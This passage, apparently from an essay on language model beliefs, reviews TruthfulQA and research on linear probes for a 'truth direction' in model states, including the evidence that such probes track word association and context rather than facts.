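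*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) uses invented facts to separate co-occurrence from factual association. In one, the capital of a country called Andoria is Copperton. Some texts mention other cities, chosen at random, alongside the right one, so "Copperton" is not the only city name that occurs with "Andoria". A model can then learn the fact only from what the sentence says about the capital. The models learned these facts in further training, so the study does not show what pretraining alone produces. The same texts could, however, go into a pretraining corpus.

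### True and false statements

In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, an early test of whether models repeat common mistakes. It consists of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The largest models they tested generally gave the fewest truthful answers.

This need not be a failure for a model that only predicts text. If a larger model is better at predicting what people write, it should also be better at predicting their mistakes. The pattern fits both the corpus-directed and the author-directed readings. It does not rule out the world-directed reading, because TruthfulQA measures only answers. A model could have a state that matches the truth and use it to work out what a misinformed person would say, as in the case Williams imagines.

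To find such a state, researchers have trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, describe several methods. The simplest takes the average state for true statements, subtracts the average for false ones, and uses the difference as a direction of truth. A method by Collin Burns and colleagues needs no labels. It looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation receive probabilities that add up to one:

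p(statement) + p(negation) = 1.

This condition rules out some candidates, but a consistent mistake satisfies it as well as the truth does. For example, someone who is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia gives that statement a probability of 1 and its negation 0. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved the stronger result that for any probe the method finds, an arbitrary probe can do equally well by the method's standard. In their experiments, probes found this way failed to detect a model's knowledge when another feature of the text was more prominent than truth.

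Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained probes on labelled statements about simple facts and found that the probes also worked well on sets of statements not used in training. But the researchers had chosen some of these sets to be uncontroversial, so that the models would be likely to understand them. Nearly everyone who writes about an uncontroversial fact gets it right, so a probe that detected what most people believe would have passed the same test.

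Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes from two methods, one by Burns and colleagues and one by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. They found that the probes did not generalize to negated statements, even when the training data included some. A state that merely linked "Australia" with "Canberra" would fail in this way, because "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" contains the same two names. The probes may therefore have found associations between words.

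Schouten and colleagues tested whether the text before a statement changes a probe's output for that statement. They used two sizes of Llama-2, the pretrained model OLMo, and a version of OLMo trained further to follow instructions. In one task, the text included the question of when New York has its shortest period of daylight, and the statement to judge was that "December" or "June" was the correct answer. Relevant facts, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere, came before the statement.

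In Llama-2 with 7 billion weights, one kind of probe sensibly gave an average probability of 0.78 to answers that the preceding facts supported and 0.24 to answers they contradicted. But when Schouten and colleagues replaced those facts with unrelated ones, the probability shifted about 90% as much as it had with the relevant facts, and random characters shifted it about as much as the relevant facts had. These probes were trained on statements with nothing before them. When the probes were trained on statements that followed relevant facts, irrelevant text still had 50 to 60% of the effect of relevant facts.

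A direction that shifts with random characters at the start of a paragraph is at best a noisy record of the facts, because the length of a day in New York does not depend on those characters. The direction may reflect what seems likely to be called correct in this particular text, which is closer to the corpus-directed reading. It could also reflect what the writer accepts, since a writer who has just stated a fact will usually accept what follows from it.

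A second task fits less well with the idea that the direction records what the writer believes. The text described a picture that the model could not see, such as one of four children playing in water, and the statement to judge was that the children were wet. The same kind of probe gave statements supported by the description an average of 0.67 when the text called the description correct and 0.71 when it called the description incorrect. If the direction recorded the writer's beliefs, a rejected description should have supported the statement less. The words of the description seem to have mattered more than whether the writer endorsed them. One can often guess the right label in this collection from the statement alone, so its results need some caution. In the science task, further training made the probes' readings depend more on whether the text affirmed or denied the earlier facts.

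Wentao Zhu and colleagues used stories in which a character has a false belief. According to Schouten and colleagues, linear probes could read from a model's states both what was true in the story and what the character believed. This is evidence that a model can keep a person's belief separate from the facts, as the author-directed reading requires. But the story determines both, so a state that matches what is true in the story still matches something in the text.

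In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a belief-like state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Most work on truth probes has concerned the first two. Use matters most for success semantics, because a state that doesn't affect the model's predictions cannot contribute to their success.

In the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, Schouten and colleagues shifted the states for the preceding facts along the direction of truth, so that the probe gave those facts a lower probability of being true. The probability it gave to a conclusion that those facts supported then fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability it gave to contradicted conclusions rose. So the direction plays some part in how the model gets from one statement to the next. But the experiment used the same direction to make the change and to measure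 its effect, and it did not measure whether the model predicted text any better or worse. Testing that would require passages in which a popular falsehood comes next, so that a state matching the truth and a state matching common opinion would have different effects on the log loss.
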